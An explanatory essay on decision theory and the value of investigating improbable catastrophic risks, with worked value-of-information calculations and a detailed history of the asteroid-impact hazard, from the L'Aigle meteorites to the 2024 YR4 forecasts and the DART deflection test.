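# Does a Low Prior Probability Justify Refusing to Investigate a Speculative Catastrophic Risk?

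## The question, and how to calculate what an investigation is worth

A speculative risk is a proposed danger whose existence or mechanism has not been established by direct evidence. For example, some people have suggested that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, and biologists have asked whether mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made yet, could overrun other living things. Many people think such catastrophes are too improbable to be worth studying. Others reply that research costs little compared with the possible loss, and that without it nobody knows whether the low probability estimate is right.

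The prior probability, or prior, is the probability someone gives a claim before investigating it. A low prior counts against investigating, but the decision also depends on how much the catastrophe would destroy, whether anyone could do something about it, what the countermeasure would cost, and how well the investigation can tell a real danger from an imaginary one. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way of combining these quantities.

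### Believing in a risk, paying to reduce it, paying to study it

People who argue about far-fetched dangers often treat believing in a danger, paying for protection against it, and paying for a study of it as a single decision. Each requires a different level of probability. Believing a claim, in the everyday sense, means thinking it more likely true than false. Buying protection requires a much lower probability. Homeowners insure against fire while fully expecting that their houses will not burn. Paying for a study can require an even lower probability, because a study usually costs a small fraction of what the protection costs, and whoever commissions it can choose to do nothing afterwards.

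In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only the interests of people now alive and conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention. They rely mainly on published estimates of the risks, but say their argument does not need these to be accurate: "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value."

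A sceptic who says "I don't believe it" has not settled whether the risk is worth investigating. Likewise, an advocate who wins money for a study has not shown that a countermeasure is justified, and a funder can consistently pay for the study while expecting it to find nothing.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) defines the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, meaning how much people would lose if it happened. Decisions also depend on reducibility, the share of the risk that a feasible countermeasure would remove. An investigation can improve estimates of all three. It may show that the danger is likelier than people thought, that the event would be a local accident rather than a catastrophe, or that a cheap precaution would remove most of the risk. The investigation is valuable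 because any of these findings can change what people ought to do.

### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has prior odds of 1 to 999. A finding that is 90 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false multiplies those odds by 90, giving posterior odds of 90 to 999, or a probability of about 8%.

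Evidence therefore supports a claim only to the extent that it fits the claim better than it fits the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes this as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A finding that is equally likely whether or not the danger is real has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg argues in his 2017 blog post *My adventures in demonology* that much of what believers in the supernatural offer as evidence is of this kind. If the prior is exactly zero, no likelihood ratio can raise it.

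In most sciences the choice of prior matters little, because accumulating evidence outweighs it. Beard and his co-authors, who reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, point out that evidence in this field is so sparse that priors have a disproportionate influence. In one case they describe, two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Any calculation of what an investigation is worth therefore has to work across a wide range of priors.

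### A worked example with a perfect study

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A countermeasure costs C = $100 billion and removes a share r = 0.5 of the loss. The probability that the danger is real is p. (If a real danger would only sometimes end in disaster, L stands for the average loss when the danger is real.)

Paying for the countermeasure brings an expected benefit of p × r × L, at a cost of C. It is worth buying when

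p > C / (rL) = $100 billion / $50 trillion = 0.002

This is the action threshold, the probability above which the countermeasure is worth its cost. Here it is 1 in 500, so someone who puts the danger at 1 in 1,000 should not buy the countermeasure based on what they know now.

Now add a perfect study, one that reveals for certain whether the danger is real. Its value of information is how much better the decision is expected to turn out because of what it may reveal, before subtracting what it costs. Below the action threshold, people would do nothing without the study. With it they still do nothing if the danger proves imaginary. If it proves real, which has probability p, they buy the countermeasure and come out ahead by rL − C, or $49.9 trillion. The study is therefore worth

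p(rL − C)

| Prior | Value of a perfect study |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $49.9 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $49.9 million |
| 1 in 50 million | about $1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $49,900 |

A perfect study that costs $1 million pays for itself at any prior above about 1 in 50 million, which is 100,000 times lower than the probability that would justify the countermeasure. This gap is what makes the argument for study attractive. But the argument fails if the prior is low enough. At 1 in a billion, even a perfect study would be worth less than a scientist's salary for a year.

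Above the action threshold, people would buy the countermeasure without a study. A study saves them that expense if the danger isn't real, which is worth (1 − p)C. The two expressions are equal at the threshold, where the value peaks at $99.8 billion. In the example, this peak is at a probability of 1 in 500, far below even odds, because the loss is so much larger than the cost of preventing half of it. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) finds the same general shape in a more elaborate model, in which demand for information rises and then falls as the believed probability increases.

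The assumptions about loss and reducibility deserve as much attention as the prior. Each row below keeps C at $100 billion.

| Loss L | Share removed r | Action threshold | Perfect study at a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior at which a $1 million perfect study breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | $49.9 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | $4.9 billion | 1 in 4.9 million |
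| $1 quadrillion | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | $99.9 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $9.9 billion | 1 in 9.9 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | $900 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| $100 trillion | 0 | none | nothing | none |

If r = 0, the study cannot improve the decision, however large the loss, because people would do the same thing whatever it found. The study also has no value if r is positive but no more than C/L, here one part in a thousand, because the countermeasure would then not be worth buying even if the danger were certain.

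That result concerns a study of probability alone, and it assumes that people already know r, which they often do not. Suppose they put the danger at 1 in 100 and think the countermeasure has a one in ten chance of removing half the loss and a nine in ten chance of doing nothing. On average it removes 5% of the loss, which puts the action threshold at 1 in 50, so they should not buy it. If a study showed that the countermeasure works, they could buy it for an expected gain of $400 billion. There is a one in ten chance of that result, so the study is worth $40 billion before anyone knows what it will find, even though it reveals nothing about whether the danger is real.

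Learning how severe the event would be can be valuable in the same way. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000, r is one half, and the severity is uncertain, with a 90% chance that the event would do almost no harm and a 10% chance that it would cost $1 quadrillion. The average loss is still $100 trillion, and the countermeasure still fails the test. A study that settled the severity would again be worth $40 billion. Investigators may be able to find out how bad the event would be or what would stop it even if they cannot find out whether the risk is real, so that inability is a weaker reason for refusing to investigate than it may seem.

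### When the study makes mistakes

No real study is perfect. Suppose a study detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no danger, which would be very good by the standards of most research. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is then 0.9/0.01 = 90.

At a prior of 1 in a million, 1,000 of every billion proposed dangers of this sort would be real. The study would catch 900 of them and raise about 10 million false alarms, so the probability of danger after a positive result would be about 900 in 10 million, or 9 in 100,000. That is ninety times the prior but less than a twentieth of the action threshold of 1 in 500. People who reason correctly would do nothing whether the result was positive or negative, so the study is worth nothing, although a perfect study at the same prior would be worth $49.9 million.

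The general condition follows from Bayes' rule. For someone who starts below the action threshold, a result matters only if it carries the posterior odds past the odds at the threshold. Those are C/(rL − C), or 1 to 499 in the example. So the study has value only if some possible result has a likelihood ratio greater than

[(1 − p)/p] × [C/(rL − C)]

The required ratio is about 2 at a prior of 1 in 1,000, about 20 at 1 in 10,000, about 2,000 at 1 in a million, and about 2 million at 1 in a billion. Each tenfold drop in the prior means the evidence has to be almost exactly ten times as strong.

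When a positive result does clear the bar, its value is

0.9 × p(rL − C) − 0.01 × (1 − p)C

The first term is the gain from catching real dangers, and the second is the money wasted on false alarms. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, the study is worth $43.9 billion, nearly as much as a perfect one. At 1 in 10,000 it is worth $3.5 billion, and at about 1 in 45,000 it is worth nothing. A 1% false alarm rate and a few missed dangers raise this break-even prior from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 45,000, a factor of about 1,100. The study's own cost has little effect. Making it free instead of charging $1 million moves the break-even point by only about 0.1%. The $100 billion spent after each false alarm matters far more. The low cost of research is therefore an incomplete argument for studying a very improbable danger, because acting on a wrong result can be expensive.

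No government would spend $100 billion on the strength of a single positive study. It would order another, so a study that would be worthless on its own can be worth buying as a first screen. Suppose the second study has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent, and the government commissions it only after a positive result. Two positive results together have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100, well above the 2,000 needed when the prior is 1 in a million. The pair is worth about $30 million. At $1 million per study, its expected cost is only about $1.01 million, because the second study is seldom needed.

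The weak point is the assumption that the two teams' results are independent. If both teams rely on the same mistaken theory or faulty instrument, the second positive result adds little evidence to the first.

For very improbable dangers, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every true case. Suppose an investigation looks only for an unmistakable sign of the danger. It finds that sign in just 10% of the cases where the danger is real, but it raises a false alarm in only 1 in 100,000 cases where it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 10,000. At a prior of 1 in a million, this investigation is worth about $4 million, while the study that catches nine dangers in ten is worth nothing on its own.

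Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. A test is useful only between the two. In the worked example, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, investigating is useful when the prior probability is between about 1 in 45,000 and about 1 in 50. Below that range, a single positive result would not justify acting, and above it, a negative result would not justify holding back.

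Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this kind of calculation treats every test as a yes-or-no answer with fixed error rates, while many tests give a graded reading. The best cut-off on a graded test depends on how probable the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this sets the testing threshold too high and makes testing look less useful than it is. The same holds for research on a speculative risk. An experiment whose ordinary positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 may also, on rare occasions, produce an extreme reading with a ratio in the thousands, and at a low prior only the extreme reading would justify action.

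### Good's theorem on free evidence

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note. He proved that, for a rational agent, making a free observation before choosing is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note still unpublished when he died in 1930. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

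To prove this, let f(j, k) be the contribution to expected utility from choosing act j when the observation has result k. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the hypothesis's probability times the probability of result k if that hypothesis is true times the utility of act j in that case. Someone who chooses without looking must pick one act for every result, and can obtain at most max_j Σ_k f(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and obtains Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second sum can never be smaller, because picking the same act every time remains an option. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to tax policy. A government that sets the best tax regime for each State raises total income by at least as much as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

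Investigating before acting is strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the result. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove a precise version of this in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. They define a "confidence set" containing all the beliefs at which every act that is now optimal stays optimal. Information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving belief outside that set. In the worked example, the set runs from zero up to the action threshold, so at a prior of 1 in a million, the study with a 1% false-alarm rate can't move belief outside it.

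Their example is a person deciding whether to insure against a loss. With their numbers, insurance becomes worthwhile when the probability of loss reaches about 0.334. A small piece of news is worthless to someone who puts the probability well below that figure, because even bad news would not lead them to buy insurance. The same news is most useful to someone right at the threshold, who is otherwise indifferent between buying and not buying.

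Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small quantity of information can be worth nothing. Whether this supports refusing to investigate a very improbable danger depends on what "small" means. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it can be expected to move beliefs. By this measure, even the first small quantity has positive value if the decision-maker gets the most useful information of that amount, but it is worth nothing at almost every prior if they get the least useful kind. A small expected movement can come from a certain but slight shift or from a slight chance of a very large one, and only the large shift can change a decision when the prior is far from the threshold for acting. De Lara and Gossner find the same contrast between small signals that arrive continuously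 and a rare event that moves belief in one jump. A small research budget on a remote danger should therefore go towards looking for the rare decisive result.

Ahmed and Salow list the assumptions of Good's theorem. The observation must be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities. It must not affect the events on which the success of the available acts depends. The agent must maximise expected utility and update beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that the agent's new probabilities are the old ones conditional on what was learned.

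Ahmed and Salow also give a case in which looking does harm. A clock has a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" seems more likely, although it is false. Whatever the true position, a glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely. Suppose the viewer is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Without looking, the viewer sensibly declines both, but after looking, the viewer buys the losing one. The case depends on the disputed view that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly which evidence they have received, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the dispute.

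For speculative risks, the more ordinary failures matter more. Studies cost money and take up experts' time. An experiment may create some of the danger it is meant to measure. And governments do not always respond to evidence as the theorem requires. The earlier example had a prior of 1 in a million and a study with a 1% rate of false alarms. If officials would panic and buy the countermeasure after any positive result, the expected gain from catching real dangers is $45 million and the expected waste is $1 billion. The study's value is then about minus $955 million, and it would be right to refuse to commission it even if it were free. The harm comes from the expected overreaction, so the case against the study is only as strong as the evidence that officials would overreact.

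### Barrett's estimate for global catastrophes

The numbers in the worked example are invented. In *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barrett (2017) tried the exercise with figures from the research literature. In his decision tree, the decision-maker first chooses whether to conduct research, then whether to invest in reducing the risk. The research reveals whether the risk is high or low, which the decision-maker would otherwise not know when making the second choice.

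Barrett's numerical model covers three dangers and two countermeasures. For the dangers he assumes these annual probabilities of a global catastrophe:

- For visible asteroids and comets more than a kilometre across, he starts from one impact in 300,000 years and keeps 15% of that, since surveys had already found and cleared most of them.
- For dark comets that telescopes can easily miss, he allows anything from zero to four times one in 300,000.
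- For nuclear war, he uses a range from zero to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value.

He also multiplies both impact figures by an uncertainty factor between one half and two. The first countermeasure is tracking and redirecting asteroids, which costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible objects and does nothing about the others. The second is a year's stock of very cheap food for all 7 billion people then alive, which costs $1.8 trillion. It removes between 10% and 90% of each of the three risks. A computer then draws 10,000 random combinations of these values.

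Barrett ranks the countermeasures by how much each reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar, so he doesn't have to put a dollar value on the end of civilisation, for which he cites published values from $10 billion to infinity. Asteroid tracking is more cost-effective in 99.9% of the simulations when the analysis leaves out nuclear war, but food stocks are more cost-effective in 80% of them when nuclear war is included. He calculates that perfect information about the uncertain quantities would be worth $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it.

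The increase makes sense because adding nuclear war to the model creates doubt about which countermeasure to buy, and research could resolve it. The $400 million is harder to interpret. If tracking is the best option in 99.9% of simulations, research would almost never change the choice, and by Good's reasoning, information that never changes a choice has no value. But Barrett notes that his formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. Some of the $400 million may come from that feature, and the figure is not directly comparable with the p(rL − C) of the worked example.

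The model also has no action threshold. Doing nothing scores zero per dollar, so any countermeasure with any effect scores higher, and research can never lead to the conclusion that the danger is too small to act on. The model can help someone who has already decided to spend money on catastrophes choose between asteroids and food, but it can't help a sceptic decide whether to spend anything.

Barrett calls the models "very simple, notional" and says that they leave out the latest survey results. They also leave out the actual cost of research, treat the dangers as independent, hold the probabilities constant over time and count every event above a single threshold as equally catastrophic. Perfect information is an upper limit that no real project would reach. His figures show that the calculation is feasible and that its result can change fivefold when one more danger is added. For all three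 of his dangers, researchers have some history to estimate from. They can use impact craters and sky surveys for asteroids and comets, and decades of nuclear crises for war. A danger that has never come close to happening has no such record, so the estimated value of a study depends much more on a guessed prior.

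## Asteroid impacts: a dismissed risk that a survey measured and largely removed

Asteroids, which are rocky or metallic bodies that orbit the Sun, and comets, which are similar but contain a lot of ice, sometimes hit the Earth. Collisions big enough to cause a worldwide disaster are so rare that nobody has recorded one, and before about 1980 hardly anyone treated them as a danger to plan for. Astronomers have since found most of the asteroids large enough to do such damage and calculated that none of those they found will hit in the next century. Advocates of studying other improbable dangers can cite this success, but how far it supports their case depends on why the survey worked.

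### The stones of Lucé and L'Aigle

For much of the eighteenth century, educated Europeans doubted that stones fell from the sky. In September 1768, people near Lucé in north-western France heard a loud bang and found a hot stone half buried in the ground. A priest sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, where three members, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, analysed it. They found iron, sulphur and stony matter, and concluded that lightning had struck a local rock.

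In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in a book that fireballs, falling stones and certain lumps of natural iron were all solid bodies from space. He had collected reports from different countries and centuries and noticed how well they agreed. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found nickel in stones from several separate falls. In April 1803 thousands of stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot interviewed witnesses, mapped where the stones lay, and established that nobody had seen such stones in the district before.

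Historians now dispute much of the popular story that the Academy ruled that stones could not fall from the sky, because there were no stones in the sky, and held to this until Biot proved it wrong. The Academy's committee examined a particular stone and gave a verdict on that stone, not a general ruling. Chladni's book, Howard's chemistry and several well-witnessed falls in the 1790s had already persuaded many scientists before Biot's work.

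The Academy did investigate, and still got the wrong answer. In 1768 nobody knew what a stone from space should contain, so the chemists were about as likely to find iron and sulphur whether the stone had fallen or not. With a likelihood ratio close to 1, they were left with their prior, which favoured lightning. Thousands of unfamiliar stones scattered over one small district on one afternoon were much harder to explain unless they had fallen from the sky.

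### A hazard that few people took seriously

Astronomers discovered the first asteroid in 1801, but did not find one whose orbit crosses the Earth's until 1932. Within a decade, the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson was writing about what would happen if such an asteroid hit. He thought that the Earth "probably goes at least a hundred thousand years between collisions". *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as the earliest estimate in its comparison.

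In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in much of what followed, lists several scientists who repeated Watson's point over the next thirty years. Two of them, the astronomer Ernst Öpik and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, suggested that impacts might explain mass extinctions. Other scientists ignored the idea. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid heading for the Earth, but nothing came of that either.

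Meanwhile, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that impacts, not volcanoes, had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona and similar features. Geologists used rocks from the Apollo missions to date parts of the Moon's surface, then counted the craters there to calculate how often objects had hit the Earth and Moon. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their collaborators reported a layer at Gubbio in Italy rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Geologists recognised the crater, at Chicxulub in Mexico, about a decade later.

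By then asteroid impact was no longer a strictly speculative risk, because direct evidence had established that large impacts happen. People still doubted whether something so rare deserved a government's attention. In July 1981 NASA, the US space agency, held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, where astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts considered whether civilisation was at risk and what anyone could do about it. They drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed nuclear explosives in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that Shoemaker, the chairman, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

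Conference organisers and journal editors were also wary. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected an abstract by Chapman and his colleague David Morrison on the present-day hazard, partly because they feared it would distort a sober discussion of past extinctions. After an appeal, they allowed a poster. *Science* later declined to send the pair's full paper out for review. *Nature* published it in 1994, and it became the standard assessment of the hazard.

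When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroid impacts, columnists made fun of him. Chapman calls such ridicule the "giggle factor" and thinks it helped keep NASA away from the subject. This resembles the reputation traps that Huw Price describes.

The sceptics also had better reasons for doubt than embarrassment. In 1990 a House of Representatives committee directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. The second study led to a closed meeting in 1992 at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and many of those attending came from the Star Wars missile-defence programme. Several participants had based their work on a flawed analysis that exaggerated the danger from small objects, which burn up in the atmosphere. Journalists suspected that weapons scientists needed a new enemy after the Cold War and that some astronomers wanted new telescopes.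 These suspicions were not evidence about how often asteroids hit the Earth, but they were reasonable grounds for checking the advocates' numbers.

The House committee had granted that the chances of a large impact were extremely small, but thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat" because the consequences would be so large. The detection study, which Morrison chaired, reported in 1992. It proposed a Spaceguard Survey using six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years the survey would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre across, or about three quarters of all the dangerous objects if comets, which are harder to find, were included. NASA printed few copies of the report, issued no press release and in effect declined to build the telescopes.

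Six years later, in 1998, NASA agreed to a cheaper version of the survey and told Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. Astronomers had watched a comet strike Jupiter in 1994, and a further study had shown that modest telescopes with modern electronic detectors could carry out the survey.

Chapman, who had no funding to search for asteroids, thought in 1998 that a better search was worth its cost but that building interceptors in advance was not. He also thought many other hazards were more urgent. His position matches the case in the previous section's worked example where the probability is too low to justify a countermeasure but high enough to justify a study.

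### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

Finding an asteroid does not change its orbit. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the traffic but is indispensable for deciding when to walk. Gravity determines an asteroid's path almost completely, so each one either will hit the Earth in the next hundred years or will not. The probability of impact reflects astronomers' uncertainty, and observation can move it very close to zero or one.

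The work starts with an estimate of how many asteroids there are. Astronomers scan the sky and count how many of the asteroids they see are already in the catalogue. If 79% are, the catalogue contains roughly 79% of the population. Alan Harris, an astronomer whom NASA commissioned to assess the survey, explained this method in a *Nature* commentary that Morrison (2008) reprinted in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*. By June 2008 the catalogue held 742 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, out of a total that Harris estimated at 940.

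The raw ratio is a little too optimistic, because astronomers discover the easily visible asteroids first and then keep seeing them again. Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015), in *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, describe the correction, which involves simulating how a telescope would survey a realistic model population. (Two of the paper's six authors are called Alan W. Harris, and one of them wrote the *Nature* commentary.)

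Morrison (2005) explains in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that telescopes with mirrors about a metre wide are enough to find kilometre-sized asteroids. Software picks out the points of light that move, and amateur astronomers make many of the follow-up observations. An asteroid that will eventually hit the Earth normally passes it many times first, so the search is likely to find it decades before impact. Further observations then fix the orbit well enough to predict the asteroid's path for about a century.

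Astronomers can then remove the asteroid from the pool of unknown objects. The National Research Council gives an average collision rate of 1.6 in a billion per year for each near-Earth asteroid. For 940 asteroids larger than a kilometre, that makes

940 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ impacts per year,

or one in about 670,000 years. If astronomers find 85% of them and none is on course to hit, 141 unknown ones remain. The same multiplication then gives one impact in about 4.4 million years. Nothing in space has changed, but the probability that people should act on has fallen by 85%.

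| Diameter of object | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 | 2,000 years | local |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 years | regional |
| 300 m | 2,000 | 100,000 years | continental |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 years | possibly global |
| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million years | mass extinction |

These are the National Research Council's rough averages. It compares asteroid sizes by multiplying the deaths an impact would cause by how often one happens. Before the survey, the total was more than 1,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, nearly all from the rare impacts with global effects. With 85% of the kilometre-sized asteroids found, it was 91. The Council credits the survey with the drop, although lower estimates of the number of mid-sized asteroids also contributed. Both totals are averages over a very long period in which almost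 every year has no deaths and one year has a billion.

Counting asteroids lowered the estimated risk even for sizes that the survey had mostly missed. Harris found that there are fewer objects between about 50 and 500 metres across than earlier studies had assumed. His new count lowered the estimate of expected deaths that a follow-up survey would address from about 300 a year to about 80.

By 2015 astronomers had found about 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre. They had probably found all those larger than about 4 kilometres, and Harris and colleagues knew of no threat from any of that size. The European Space Agency NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) lists 41,958 known near-Earth asteroids. Of these and the known near-Earth comets, 1,992 have some calculated chance of hitting the Earth, but most of those chances are minute. One newly found object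 ranked among the ten most concerning with a combined probability of about 1 in 120,000 for possible impacts in 2052 and 2102. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile was just beginning a survey that should increase the numbers rapidly.

The early theorists had also come fairly close to the true impact rate. Nugent and colleagues compare estimates of how often an asteroid larger than 140 metres hits the Earth. Öpik estimated 4.6 in 100,000 per year in 1958, and studies published in 2021 and 2024 both estimated 4 in 100,000. Nugent and colleagues also simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, three of which hit the Earth. Scaled to the estimated real population of 22,800, that gives 9 in 100,000 per year. One hit more or fewer would have changed the estimate to 12 or 6 in 100,000.

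The estimates agree less closely than those figures suggest. The highest of the eight, which run from Watson's in 1941 to the 2025 paper, is about fifty times the lowest, though Watson did not specify an asteroid size. Estimates for asteroids larger than a kilometre, which matter most for global catastrophe, have varied more. Still, a factor of fifty over 84 years is small compared with the ten-million-fold gap between the two influenza estimates. Nugent and colleagues infer that undiscovered asteroids probably resemble the known ones, except for objects from other solar systems. They knew of only two of these, and surveys might be systematically missing others.

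### 2024 YR4: a probability that rose and then collapsed

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres across, two days after it had passed the Earth. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, records how its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 changed:

| Date | Estimated probability of hitting the Earth |
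|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | well below 1% |

The figures come from NASA's calculation centre. Two European groups, working independently from the same observations, calculated lower peaks of 2.8% and 2.3%.

A simple geometric effect explains most of the rise in the estimated chance of a collision, though the rise looks like mounting evidence of one. Early observations fit many orbits, which put the asteroid somewhere along a very long strip on the day of the possible impact. The chance of a hit is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth takes up. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance is about 1%. If better observations shorten it to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. As the strip shortens further, the Earth usually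 ends up outside it, and the chance falls to zero. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, anticipated this effect and in January calculated a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1% as more observations came in.

If an impact probability of 3.1% is well calibrated, about 97 in 100 such alarms should come to nothing. The alarm was still not a mistake, because it prompted more observations. Observatories around the world published over 500, which settled the question in under eight weeks.

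By late January the asteroid had met the recommended conditions for starting to plan a space mission: an impact probability above 1%, a diameter above 50 metres, and a possible impact within 50 years. The international group responsible for such planning decided to wait. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, so a few months' delay would do little harm, and further observations would probably show that no mission was needed. If it had faded from view while the risk remained, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look, leaving four years to act. Astronomers also lacked the giant Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which had collapsed in 2020. A radar specialist whom Borzych interviewed said it would probably have ruled out the impact early on.

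When the asteroid faded from view, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and most people expected no more news before 2028. But astronomers observed it twice with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, and NASA (2026) announced that it would pass 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports the same conclusion. The forecast changed because astronomers knew the orbit more precisely, not because the orbit itself had changed. The most recent study, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), puts the asteroid's diameter at 61 metres and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

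False alarms about asteroids cost little, unlike the $100 billion false alarms in the worked example, because astronomers can nearly always look again before anyone has to pay for a countermeasure. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit Earth in 2028, and they withdrew the warning a day later. Chapman was annoyed by the damage to astronomers' credibility, but pointed out that the mistake had only changed the odds from "very unlikely" to "zero", and that nobody had started spending money on a defence.

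### Deflecting an asteroid, and what the search cost

The search would be worth much less if nobody could act on a warning. Asteroid deflection was only theoretical until September 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Nugent and colleagues report that the collision, part of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), changed the asteroid's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and the time it takes to circle its companion by 33 minutes.

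Even a change of 2.6 millimetres per second adds up to about 820 kilometres over ten years. It also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, which roughly triples the displacement, to about 2,500 kilometres. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres, so one DART-sized push ten years ahead would prevent only a glancing hit, while the same push thirty years ahead could prevent most hits. Finding asteroids decades ahead is therefore valuable, and more so if we can also deflect them.

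DART does not settle whether we could deflect the asteroids that account for most of the risk. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times the mass of one 150 metres wide. Harris and colleagues think that a series of spacecraft could deflect objects possibly up to a kilometre across, but nobody has tried. For anything larger, planners would probably have to consider nuclear explosives. Morrison acknowledged in a 2005 article that the technology for the most dangerous asteroids did not exist, but he expected governments to find a way if they knew a billion lives were at stake. With several decades to prepare, that seems likely but not certain.

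Morrison's 2005 article puts NASA's spending on the survey at only about $3 million a year, plus voluntary work and other in-kind contributions. It compares this with the expected US losses from impacts and finds that the survey would be justified even if only American taxpayers paid for it.

These published figures give a rough estimate of the cost per life saved, based on the risk as it appeared before the survey began. At 1,000 expected deaths a year, asteroid impacts would cause 100,000 expected deaths over a century without a survey. If the survey gave warning of 90% of that danger, and warnings allowed people to prevent half the deaths, it would save 45,000 expected lives. Ten years at $3 million a year costs $30 million, or about $670 per life. The more expensive system proposed in 1992 would have cost $300 million over 25 years and covered three quarters of the danger, or $8,000 per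 life by the same calculation.

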